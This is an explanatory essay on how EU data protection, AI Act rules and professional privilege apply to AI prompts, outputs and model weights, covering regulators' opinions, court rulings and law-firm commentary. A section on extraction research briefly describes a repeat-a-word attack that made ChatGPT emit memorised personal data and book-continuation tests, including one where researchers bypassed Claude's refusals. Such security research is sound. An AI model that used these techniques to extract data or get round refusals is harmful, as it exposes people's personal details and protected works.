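The European Commission published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. Under the draft, if a maker presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, even if the maker never mentions them. The chatbot would then be high-risk. Banning those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if, for example, the company's advertisements show a manager using the chatbot to sort CVs.

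This stops companies from advertising a use and disclaiming it in the small print. But it covers too much, because the maker of a system that most people use for recipes and birthday poems would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The maker could respond by clearly excluding hiring in all its materials. Kretschmer and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by the EU's member states that would have let providers of general-purpose systems avoid high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses, if they did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

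If the maker does exclude hiring, the bakery may become the provider under Article 25. It would then need to document and assess a system it can't inspect, and the maker wouldn't have to help. Alternatively, pasting in some CVs may not count as modifying the intended purpose. In that case the bakery has misused the chatbot, but neither company has a provider's duties, and the rule is under-inclusive. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify this.

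A test based on information flow would avoid the problem of undeclared purposes. The duty could apply whenever someone puts job applicants' personal details into an AI system and the resulting ranking reaches the person who decides whom to interview. This would cover the bakery and the Toronto recruiter, whatever purpose the software's maker had declared. Kretschmer and colleagues favour a related approach that focuses on the data people feed into a system in use. They would back it with liability for harm, so firms would have to know what their inputs were.

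But such a duty starts only when somebody uses the system, so it couldn't require the maker to test for bias before the first sale. It would also be hard to enforce against the bakery, because the main evidence is the manager's chat history, and a rejected applicant has no reason to ask for it.

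## Personal data in prompts, in outputs and in the weights

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, already has a trigger of this kind. It applies whenever an organisation processes personal data, whether it uses an AI model, a spreadsheet or a filing cabinet. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) gives the current definition of personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Processing covers almost anything people do with data, including collecting, storing, reading, sending and deleting it.

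Classifying by information flow works well for prompts and outputs, which move from one party to another. Weights are harder to classify this way because a model trained on personal data may still contain some of it. If it does, the weights file is both an artifact and a store of that data, and anyone who copies the file also passes on the personal data in it.

### Controllers, processors and purposes

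Suppose a housing association in Rotterdam uses an AI model to summarise complaints from its tenants. One of them, Mr de Vries, writes that his flat is damp and that he has been behind with the rent since he lost his job. The association's duties depend on four things:

- **Controller.** This is the party that decides why and how to process the data. Here it is the association.
- **Processor.** This is a party that processes the data for the controller and on its instructions, such as a company that hosts the model. The two need a written contract.
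- **Purpose.** The controller must settle the reason for the processing in advance, and can't freely reuse the data for an incompatible one.
- **Transfer abroad.** Sending personal data to a recipient outside the European Economic Area requires a further safeguard, such as a Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or a standard set of contract clauses.

The controller has most of the duties. It needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the tenant's interests. It must also tell tenants what it does with their data, keep the data secure, and answer requests to see, correct or delete it. A processor mainly has to follow the controller's instructions, protect the data and report breaches to it.

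These roles follow from what each company does. If the host uses Mr de Vries's complaint to train its own next model, it has chosen its own purpose for the data and becomes a controller for that training. It then needs its own legal basis, and the association needs one for handing over the complaint. If a manager at the association asks the same model which tenants are likely to miss next month's rent, the association is using repair complaints to judge people's finances, which may not be allowed.

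### The same model, hosted and local

If the association picks an open-weight model, it can run the same weights in several ways.

| Where the model runs | Who else receives the complaint | That company's role | Transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The association's own server | Nobody | None | No |
| A server the association rents in Amsterdam | The cloud company | Processor | Only if someone outside the area can get at the data |
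| A US company's service, under a contract that bars any use of its own | The US company | Processor | Yes |
| A US company's service that trains on inputs | The US company | Processor for the summary, controller for the training | Yes |

Local deployment therefore removes the need for a processor contract and avoids the transfer rules, which can be a real advantage. Transfers to China were central to some regulators' orders against DeepSeek. But the association is the controller in every row, so it has to explain itself to Mr de Vries even if the complaint never leaves the building.

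The model's developer has no role in the first two rows because it never receives the complaint. This differs greatly from the AI Act, under which a system's provider has duties before anybody uses it.

The summary is personal data too, even if it is wrong. Suppose Mr de Vries threatened to complain to the council and the model wrote that he had threatened the caretaker. He could demand a correction regardless of whose server the model ran on. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) likewise says that organisations must let people exercise their rights over inputs and outputs, whether they run a model locally or rent it through an API. Those that rent one must also settle who is responsible before they start.

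### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

Before Mr de Vries wrote anything, the developer had trained the model on a very large number of web pages, many of them about real people. In the view of Hamburg's regulator, keeping the weights on its server does not mean that the association also stores personal data about those people. The regulator's argument starts from how a model handles text.

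Software first splits the text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone. Training then adjusts the weights to reflect which tokens tend to follow which, so the model produces "ller" after "Mü" more often than "he", which would complete *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The regulator considers this a pattern in the language rather than a fact about Ms Müller.

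The legal step is to compare tokens with things the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these refers to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, while tokens and the links between them don't. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results.

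Three practical conclusions follow:

- Storing a language model isn't processing, so the GDPR doesn't apply to the file.
- People can demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model.
- If a developer broke the law in training, other organisations can still lawfully use the model.

The argument from tokens seems to prove too much, because it would also show that an ordinary text file contains no personal data. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, and she is identified by their order, not by any single number. The regulator has a partial answer. A key turns an encrypted file back into the exact original, while nothing can turn weights back into the whole training set. That is true, but the GDPR covers any information about a person, so weights could still contain personal data even if most of the training set can't be recovered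 from them.

The regulator's fallback argument is that attacks on language models may well be illegal and take disproportionate effort, and the Court of Justice disregards ways of identifying someone that meet either condition. This is a better argument, but it depends on how hard extraction is.

Other German regulators are more cautious. The federal data protection commissioner said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). Baden-Wuerttemberg's regulator accepts that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

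### The European Data Protection Board's two-part test

Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the large American technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board for a common answer. The Board brings together the national regulators. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board declined to give a single answer for all models. It said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that information can relate to a person even in a coded form that only a machine can read.

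A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

1. Somebody extracts personal data about people in the training data from the model itself, with little or no use of prompts.
2. Somebody obtains such data by prompting the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The Board requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and what else they know. Some models can never pass this test, such as one trained on recordings of a person in order to imitate her voice.

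The Board also accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only a company's employees can use, because strangers will try more kinds of attack. So the same weights might be anonymous inside a company and stop being anonymous on release. But the Board wants regulators to allow for unintended disclosure, as happened when the first Llama model leaked.

The developer has to supply the evidence, which can include how it chose and filtered the training data, techniques that limit what a model retains about any one record, and the results of simulated attacks. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. A regulator who isn't convinced by the documents can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Filters that block personal data in the outputs help against extraction through prompts but not against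 direct extraction from the weights. They help even less with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can leave them out.

The Board also disagrees with Hamburg about models trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, an organisation that deploys it must appropriately assess how the developer trained it, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. The assessment should be more thorough when the use is riskier. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach doesn't affect later users. It is hard to see how a housing association could investigate a developer's training data, though the public summary that the AI Act requires would be a start.

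Taken literally, the test is very strict. Anyone can ask a chatbot when Angela Merkel was born, without attacking the model, and the correct answer is personal data about someone in the training data. The Board makes no exception for public figures, so probably no general-purpose chatbot has anonymous weights, though a small model that sorts e-mail into folders might. The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, which could adopt a milder test.

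### What researchers have extracted

In 2023 a team led from Google DeepMind told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions the model began producing other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. The researchers confirmed this by searching about nine terabytes of web text they had collected. For roughly $200 in fees they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, and about 17% of the outputs they examined contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

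The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection objects that the $200 covered only the queries, not the expertise, the time or the comparison with a large body of web text. But the researchers needed that comparison to prove that the model had memorised the passages. A fraudster who extracts a name and phone number doesn't need it, because they can check the number by calling it.

Later experiments used books, because anyone can check the result against the original. In 2025 researchers from Stanford, Cornell and West Virginia University gave open-weight models 50-token passages from throughout a book and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. A probability of one half requires an average of about 98.6% for each correct token, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached at least one half for 42%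 of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with about 4% for Meta's first Llama. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel, the share for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%.

Closed models can have the same weakness. In January 2026 a Stanford team published tests of four closed models, all of which are now old. The team gave each model the opening of a book and kept asking it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 about 70%. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 96%, but only after the researchers bypassed its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%.

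A novel isn't personal data, so these results bear on the GDPR only indirectly, but they show that "no text is stored" is a poor description of what some weights contain. They also suggest who is at risk, because models memorise text mainly when it appears many times in the training data, as a bestseller does. A complaint that Mr de Vries once posted on a forum is probably unrecoverable. The risk is greater for a politician's biography, the home address of someone whose story went viral, or a phone number in the footer of a thousand web pages.

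In the 2025 study, access to the weights let researchers read the probabilities directly from the model's calculations without any company noticing or stopping them.

In November 2025, two courts ruled on a similar question in copyright law, whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of nine German song lyrics, because simple prompts made the models output them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy", because they didn't store Getty's photographs and never had. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, while Getty didn't claim that the weights held its photographs and argued that copying during training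 was enough to make them an infringing copy. OpenAI appealed, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Neither ruling settles the GDPR question, because a fact about a person can be personal data even when a model puts it in new words.

### EDPS v SRB: personal for one holder, not for another

The Board's test depends on what people can do with a model, which varies from person to person. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in September 2025, in a case unrelated to AI.

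The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that winds up failing banks. After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and it invited them to comment. It replaced their names with random codes. According to the German blog datenschutz notizen, only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The SRB then passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and some of those affected complained that nobody had told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set that ruling aside in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

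Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that, under the judgment, the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, aren't personal "in all cases and for every person", in the words quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*. Whether they are personal for a recipient depends on whether it has means of identifying the people that it is reasonably likely to use. But the SRB's duty to disclose the recipients of the data depends on the SRB's own position when it collected the comments, so it had to mention Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify any shareholder.

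The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR's definitions are identical, so the ruling applies to the GDPR too.

The housing association could replace names and addresses with codes before it sends complaints to a hosted model in prompts. If the host can't work out who "tenant 4417" is, the complaint may not be personal data for the host. The association would still have to tell tenants about the host, just as the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte. Free text can also identify a tenant without a name, as when a complaint describes its author as "the retired goalkeeper above the chip shop".

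### One set of weights, three holders

Applying the ruling to weights involves some guesswork. A year earlier, the Swiss law firm VISCHER had proposed something similar in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), which argues that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the inputs and who sees the outputs.

Suppose a developer trains a model, a cloud company hosts it for customers, and the housing association downloads it. All three hold identical files.

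| Holder | What it could use to identify people | Are the weights personal data for this holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, and unlimited tests on the model | Probably, unless it can show that extraction is very unlikely |
| Host | The weights, plus any customer prompts and outputs that it keeps | Probably, if prompts about named people get accurate answers |
| Association | The weights, without the host's filters, and whatever it knows about its tenants | Arguable, since its staff only summarise complaints |

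The developer is in the weakest position because it can compare any output with the original. The association could argue that it isn't "reasonably likely" to identify anyone, because its staff will never ask the model about strangers. A private investigator who downloaded the same file to look people up couldn't make that argument.

But the association's argument is weaker than Deloitte's would be. Deloitte couldn't identify anyone without a separate list that the SRB kept, whereas the name may be in the model itself. If a prompt produces Ms Müller's name and street, the association has identified her without help from the developer. The ruling would help a recipient more if a hospital trained a model on coded patient records and gave the weights to a university. Only the hospital holds the key to the codes, so the weights could be personal data for the hospital alone.

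A developer that publishes its weights also can't rely on the limited means of any one recipient, because it is giving them to the investigator too.

This question doesn't fit the division between artifact and information flow. If the Court's reasoning applies to weights, the legal status of the same weights can change when they move to a new holder, so inspecting the file alone couldn't determine it.

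Whether the weights are personal data matters most to people who want something removed. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the date. On Hamburg's view, he can ask only for changes to the outputs, such as a filter. If the weights are personal data, he may also have a claim about the model itself. A developer could meet that claim for its next model by changing the training data. Neither remedy would change copies of the old weights that people had already downloaded, and he has no way of finding out who has them.

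### The proposed new definition

In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR. The proposal is part of the data omnibus, which has not become law, unlike the separate Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The GDPR's current definition of personal data | Law |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Binding interpretation of the law |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Guidance for regulators |
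| Hamburg's paper | One regulator's opinion |
| The Commission's data omnibus | Proposal |
| The Council's position of October 2026 | Negotiating position |

Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person behind it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as codifying the SRB ruling. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) disagreed and urged lawmakers to drop the change. In the EDPS's view, it conflicted with the Court's rulings and would make the definition of personal data much narrower. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reports that the two bodies also wanted a definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They objected to letting the Commission alone decide when coded data stops being personal.

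Much of the dispute comes from one clause, in which the Commission proposed that data should not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. For weights, this might let a company that can't identify anyone alter a model and publish it without data protection duties, even if some people who download it can make those identifications. The SRB ruling gives little support for going that far, so the regulators seem to be right on this point.

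The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition, while Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, writes of "a relative definition of personal data" with a new article on pseudonymisation. Both accounts can be right. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reported on a September draft that left the general definition unchanged but added that pseudonymised data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), had also added a paragraph on passing such data to someone who can identify the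 people in it, which is the situation where the Commission's text is most permissive.

Supporters of reform were disappointed well before October. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained in June that the Council was giving more interpretive power to the regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

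Privacy campaigners are angrier about a different article, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when developing and running AI. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that the article's safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Companies can already use this legal basis, but according to the EDPB they must show that the interest is legitimate, that the processing is necessary and that people's rights don't outweigh the interest. The article would change little if regulators still apply all three requirements, but noyb fears that the company's interest would win automatically, which would be a major change.

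Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its own position in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

The rules on pseudonymisation would probably matter more to prompts than to weights. The housing association can replace its tenants' names with codes before it sends their complaints to a host. Nobody did that for most of the web pages that developers trained their models on.

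## Professional confidentiality: lawyers, doctors and AI services

Data protection law would let the law firm send its client's letter to a hosting company under a suitable contract. But much older professional rules also require lawyers and doctors to keep people's secrets.

The duty of confidentiality forbids them to pass on what a client or patient tells them, unless the person agrees or the law allows it. Legal privilege is a separate right that belongs to the client and lets her withhold certain evidence from a court or an opponent. Osborne Clarke's *AI tools and privilege in the UK* (2026) describes two forms in English law:

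- **Legal advice privilege** covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for giving or receiving legal advice.
- **Litigation privilege** covers confidential communications with third parties, if their main purpose is to get information or advice for a lawsuit that has begun or that somebody reasonably expects.

Doctors in England have the duty without the privilege, so a judge can order a doctor to hand over a patient's records.

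A lawyer's duty of confidentiality and the client's privilege both depend on who receives the information and on what terms. A law firm can send a client's letter to a translator who has promised to keep it secret, and the letter stays confidential even though the translator reads every word. If a partner reads the letter aloud on a train, it may lose that confidentiality, even if only one stranger is listening. If the client has waived privilege, they can't get it back.

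### What the tribunal said in *Munir*

The best-known English remarks on AI and privilege come from *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), a judgment of the Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber). "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, not the country. Lawyers usually call the judgment *Munir*, after the claimant in a second case that the judges decided with it. In both cases, legal representatives had cited court decisions that don't exist. The judges issued the judgment to the parties on 17 November 2025, and it became public on 19 February 2026, according to the Law Gazette.

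The ChatGPT uploads happened in the first case, not Ms Munir's. An immigration adviser had filed an appeal that relied on a fictitious case called *Horleston*. When the judges asked how he used AI, he said he had pasted his draft e-mails to clients, which explained Home Office decisions, into ChatGPT to improve them. He said he had also uploaded the Home Office's decision letters to get summaries for clients. He now regarded this as a data breach and said he would tell the clients and his regulators.

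In paragraph 21, the judges said that putting such letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them "on the internet in the public domain". In their view, this breaches client confidentiality and waives legal privilege. They added that "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot can summarise documents without these risks.

Headnote 4, part of the summary at the top of the judgment, repeats the warning in slightly stronger terms. Paragraph 21 advises a lawyer who has done this to consult the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, while the headnote says the matter should be referred there "in any event". The headnote also leaves out Copilot, so someone who reads only the summary sees "open-source" without the comparison that helps to explain it.

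### Problems with the reasoning

ChatGPT is not open source, because OpenAI doesn't publish the weights of the models behind it. Copilot is closed too, so a difference in licence can't be why one would be safe and the other not.

Text that someone types into ChatGPT goes to OpenAI's servers, where the company may store it and train models on it, but a stranger can't look it up on the internet either. Some ChatGPT conversations did turn up in Google searches in the summer of 2025, because users had shared them and ticked a box to make them discoverable. OpenAI then withdrew the feature. A model might also repeat a passage it was trained on, but the extraction experiments suggest that this is unlikely for a letter that appeared only once in its training data.

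Copilot also sends documents to an outside company. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Fields explains that Microsoft processes them on cloud servers that the law firm doesn't control. The business contract protects the client, since by his account it bars Microsoft from keeping the data, training on it or letting people review it. Fields concludes that the tribunal was "right by accident", because it attributed this protection to the software's design rather than the contract.

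Even product names are too vague. As Goodwin (2026) notes, many providers sell a business version of a tool they also offer to the public, and the data terms may differ significantly. ChatGPT and Copilot each come in both versions. An adviser who followed paragraph 21 by moving from a business ChatGPT account to the free Copilot could easily make his clients' letters less secure.

DeepSeek's R1 has an MIT licence, so it is much closer to open source than ChatGPT is. The law firm can run R1 on its own computer without sending the letter to anyone. Taken literally, the tribunal's words would forbid this but allow any closed model on any terms. "Open source" is therefore both over-inclusive and under-inclusive as a test for confidentiality.

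The judges also conflated confidentiality and privilege. The Home Office letters were certainly confidential, since they concerned people's immigration cases, but they were probably never privileged, because the other side wrote them. The adviser's e-mails to his clients had a much better claim to privilege.

A chatbot company generally keeps conversations as ordinary text, which is why users can scroll back and read them. Some people nevertheless object to the tribunal's reasoning on the grounds that uploading a document discloses nothing, because the software turns the text into lists of numbers. This objection would fail even if the company kept only the numbers. Fields points out that researchers at Cornell have reconstructed names, dates and financial details from such numbers without seeing the original documents.

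### What the tribunal probably meant

Peter Lee of the law firm Simmons & Simmons suggests in the Law Gazette that "open-source AI" should be read as public or consumer AI tools. He is almost certainly right. The judges seem to have used "open" to describe a service that anyone can sign up for and whose provider promises little confidentiality.

On this reading, the judges' conclusion is at least arguable. Osborne Clarke compares it with patent law, where an invention becomes public as soon as one person who is free to use the information receives it. If OpenAI is largely free to use a letter as it likes, a court could say that the adviser's firm has disclosed it to the public, even though only OpenAI has it. If OpenAI must keep the letter secret, the same argument leads to the opposite conclusion. The answer therefore depends on OpenAI's terms, which the judges didn't discuss. They also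 didn't record which kind of account the adviser had or whether he had switched off training.

The tribunal may have taken the idea of publication from official guidance to judges. The first version, from December 2023, told them to regard anything they typed into a public chatbot as published to all the world. Osborne Clarke quotes the version of October 2025, under which judges should treat public AI tools "as being capable of making public anything entered into them". This is a sensible precaution for a busy judge who can't check every company's terms, but it doesn't show that every public tool publishes what users enter. The tribunal treated it as a statement of fact. Judges in England and Wales have had a version of Copilot on their work devices since 2025, which might be why the tribunal chose it as the safe example.

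The judges didn't need the remark to decide whether to refer the adviser to his regulator over the fictitious case. They didn't refer him, because he had already reported himself, and they would have decided the same way if he had never shown ChatGPT a client's letter. Fields points out that nobody argued the confidentiality point or gave evidence about how the technology works. The High Court is free to disagree, although Osborne Clarke expects courts to find the remark highly persuasive.

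### How law firms repeated the phrase

Many lawyers will know the judgment only from law firms' summaries, and several of these copied the mistake. Ellis Jones' *Open-Source AI* (2026) calls open-source AI a "hidden threat" to privilege and describes it as increasingly popular with clients and the public, which makes sense only if the firm means chatbots in general. Birketts warns about "open-source AI platforms". Capital Law's *AI and waiver of legal professional privilege* also applies the term to an American case, *United States v. Heppner*. That case was about Claude, a closed model, and the judge never called it open source.

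Other firms were more careful. Osborne Clarke keeps the tribunal's phrase in quotation marks, and Lee explains what it normally means in software. Hill Dickinson's *One wrong click* replaces the phrase with "public AI", which is better, but it says the tribunal "held" that uploading waives privilege, when the tribunal only said so in passing.

The wrong word could do damage, because a small firm that reads one of these summaries and bans "open-source AI" may give up its local model and keep using a free, closed chatbot.

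### *Heppner* and the privacy policy

In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York did look at a provider's terms. Heppner was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that prosecutors were investigating him, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers hadn't suggested it. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home, and he argued that the government wasn't allowed to read them.

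Rakoff ruled against Heppner on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later. He rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, which resembles the English legal advice privilege, on three grounds. He also rejected, on one ground, the claim under the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. The right-hand column covers the hypothetical case in which Heppner used an open-weight model on his own laptop.

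| Rakoff's ground | Would a local model have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Claude isn't a lawyer, so Heppner wasn't communicating with one | No |
| The conversations weren't confidential | Probably |
| Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice from Claude, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use it | No |
| His lawyers neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents didn't reveal their strategy | No |

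Only one of the four grounds depends on information flow, and Heppner would probably have lost without it. Rakoff wrote that the first ground alone defeated the claim of privilege. He thought the third was a closer question, because a chatbot that a lawyer tells a client to use might count as the lawyer's agent, as an accountant sometimes does. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) therefore warns companies that even a secure in-house system won't make employees' thoughts on legal questions privileged if no lawyer is involved.

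The confidentiality ground matters most to the law firm, whose letter is already privileged. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, under which the company collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could pass them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena. He concluded that Heppner couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality. In a footnote he added that if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege, just as he would have by telling any other outsider.

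Critics think Rakoff gave the policy too much weight. A critique in Lawfare compares chatbots with cloud storage, which a law firm can use without losing privilege if the storage company takes reasonable steps to protect the files. A commentary on Mondaq objects that he didn't consider whether users could opt out of training. JD Supra's *Pause Before You Prompt* notes that many business services also reserve a right to disclose data to the government.

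The last objection is the most serious, because if a clause about disclosure to the authorities is enough to destroy confidentiality, the law firm's e-mail and document storage may fail the same test. The training clause is a better reason to deny confidentiality, because it lets the company use the text for its own purposes. But training terms vary by date and setting. Rakoff cited a version of the policy from February 2025. That August, Anthropic announced new consumer terms, under which it trains on conversations unless the user opts out. A full analysis would require knowing when Heppner had each conversation and what his settings were.

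### American rulings on work product

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight American opinions on AI and confidentiality in about four months, and treats *Heppner* as the outlier. All came from trial-level courts, so none binds other courts. Most of the rulings that reached the opposite result were about work product, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

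According to the National Law Review, attorney-client privilege depends on a reasonable expectation of confidentiality, while work product protection is lost only if someone discloses the material to an opponent or makes it substantially easier for an opponent to get. Sending notes to Anthropic might therefore end the privilege but not the work product protection. The information flow is the same in both cases, but the two doctrines forbid disclosure to different recipients.

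On the day of Rakoff's oral ruling, a judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*. A company wanted to see how a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT, and the judge refused its request because AI programs "are tools, not persons". He reasoned, in a passage quoted by Paul, Weiss, that treating uploaded text as unprotected would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

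In March, Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave fuller reasons in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Morgan was suing his former employer without a lawyer. The judge accepted that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic collect users' data, but she reasoned that Google does too, and nobody thinks everyone with a Gmail account has given up all privacy. She also thought it very unlikely that Morgan's opponent would get his conversations unless a court ordered it. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while Morgan represented himself.

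Later courts have mostly followed her, within limits:

- On 3 June, a Texas judge read an executive's ChatGPT conversations in private and ruled that they could be work product, as Haynes Boone reports. He protected most of them but ordered the executive's company to list every document from the case that it had shared with ChatGPT.
- On 4 June, another judge blocked a lender's attempt to get a self-represented opponent's records directly from OpenAI, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*.
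- On 21 October, a federal court in Florida ruled that work product protection can apply even if no lawyer directed the use of AI. The tracker maintained by Crowell (2026) adds that the court refused to protect all the conversations together. The person claiming protection must show that each document was prepared for litigation.

A Massachusetts judge distinguished *Morgan* in a case reported by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). A man in a dispute over a $2 million loan had e-mailed the papers to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent back a draft reply. The judge refused to treat the documents as work product.

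A ruling reported in December also favored disclosure, but for a reason unrelated to confidentiality. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that an expert witness's team used AI prompts to choose which documents she would read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them. The same reasoning would presumably apply if the team had run the model on its own computer.

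### Orders about the other side's documents

Dominguez Braswell protected Morgan's own thoughts but was much stricter about his opponent's confidential papers. She ordered him to name any AI tool he had used on them and barred him from putting them into ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. According to Baker Donelson's summary of her order, an AI provider's contract must forbid it to train on the material or disclose it, and must allow deletion on request.

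The two halves of her ruling are consistent. In Nissenbaum's terms, Morgan's notes to himself and his employer's personnel files have the same sender and recipient, but they are different types of information about different people, so different norms apply.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a court went further and barred litigants from putting even the other side's non-confidential documents into "open loop" AI tools, while allowing closed and secure ones. It reasoned that nobody can retrieve data once a company has trained a model on it. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) notes that both courts used such orders to manage how people handle data and left the harder questions about privilege open.

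Orders like these rightly base the test on the provider's terms, but complying with them costs money. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her order rules out most cheap consumer tools and may disadvantage people who can't afford a business service. A litigant with the necessary equipment and skill might avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own computer. The judge would presumably allow that, since no provider receives any data, but it isn't certain under an order that addresses only the provider's contract.

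### Guidance for lawyers

Professional bodies need tests that lawyers can apply before anything goes wrong. The test in the English judicial guidance is whether the tool is public. This is a rough test of information flow, since it depends on the service rather than the licence, but the guidance doesn't define what makes a service private enough.

The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, issued guidance in May 2026. According to Fields, both this guidance and Law Society material for solicitors cite the *Munir* warning. Insofar as the guidance relies on that warning, the Board uses the same test as the tribunal, and barristers have to read "open source" as "public".

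The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, had offered a more precise test in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Before lawyers enter client information into a generative AI tool, they must assess how likely people inside or outside the firm are to gain access to it. They should read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or consult someone who has. If the tool learns from its inputs in a way that could reveal the information later, lawyers need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

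The mention of people inside the firm is useful. Suppose the firm trained a local model on all its clients' old letters. No outside company would receive anything, but the model might reveal one client's plans to a colleague acting for that client's competitor. A test based only on whether data leaves the firm would miss this.

### Doctors and their vendors

US health privacy law has a simpler trigger. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), hospitals, most doctors and health insurers can't let an outside company handle identifiable patient records for them until it has signed a contract called a business associate agreement. The contract limits what the company may do with the records and requires it to protect them, report breaches, impose the same terms on its subcontractors, and, if feasible, return or destroy the records when the contract ends.

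In 2016 the US health department explained that a cloud company that stores encrypted records still needs a contract, even if it has no key to read them. That year Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million to settle a case that was partly about storing the records of more than 3,000 people with a cloud company that hadn't signed such a contract.

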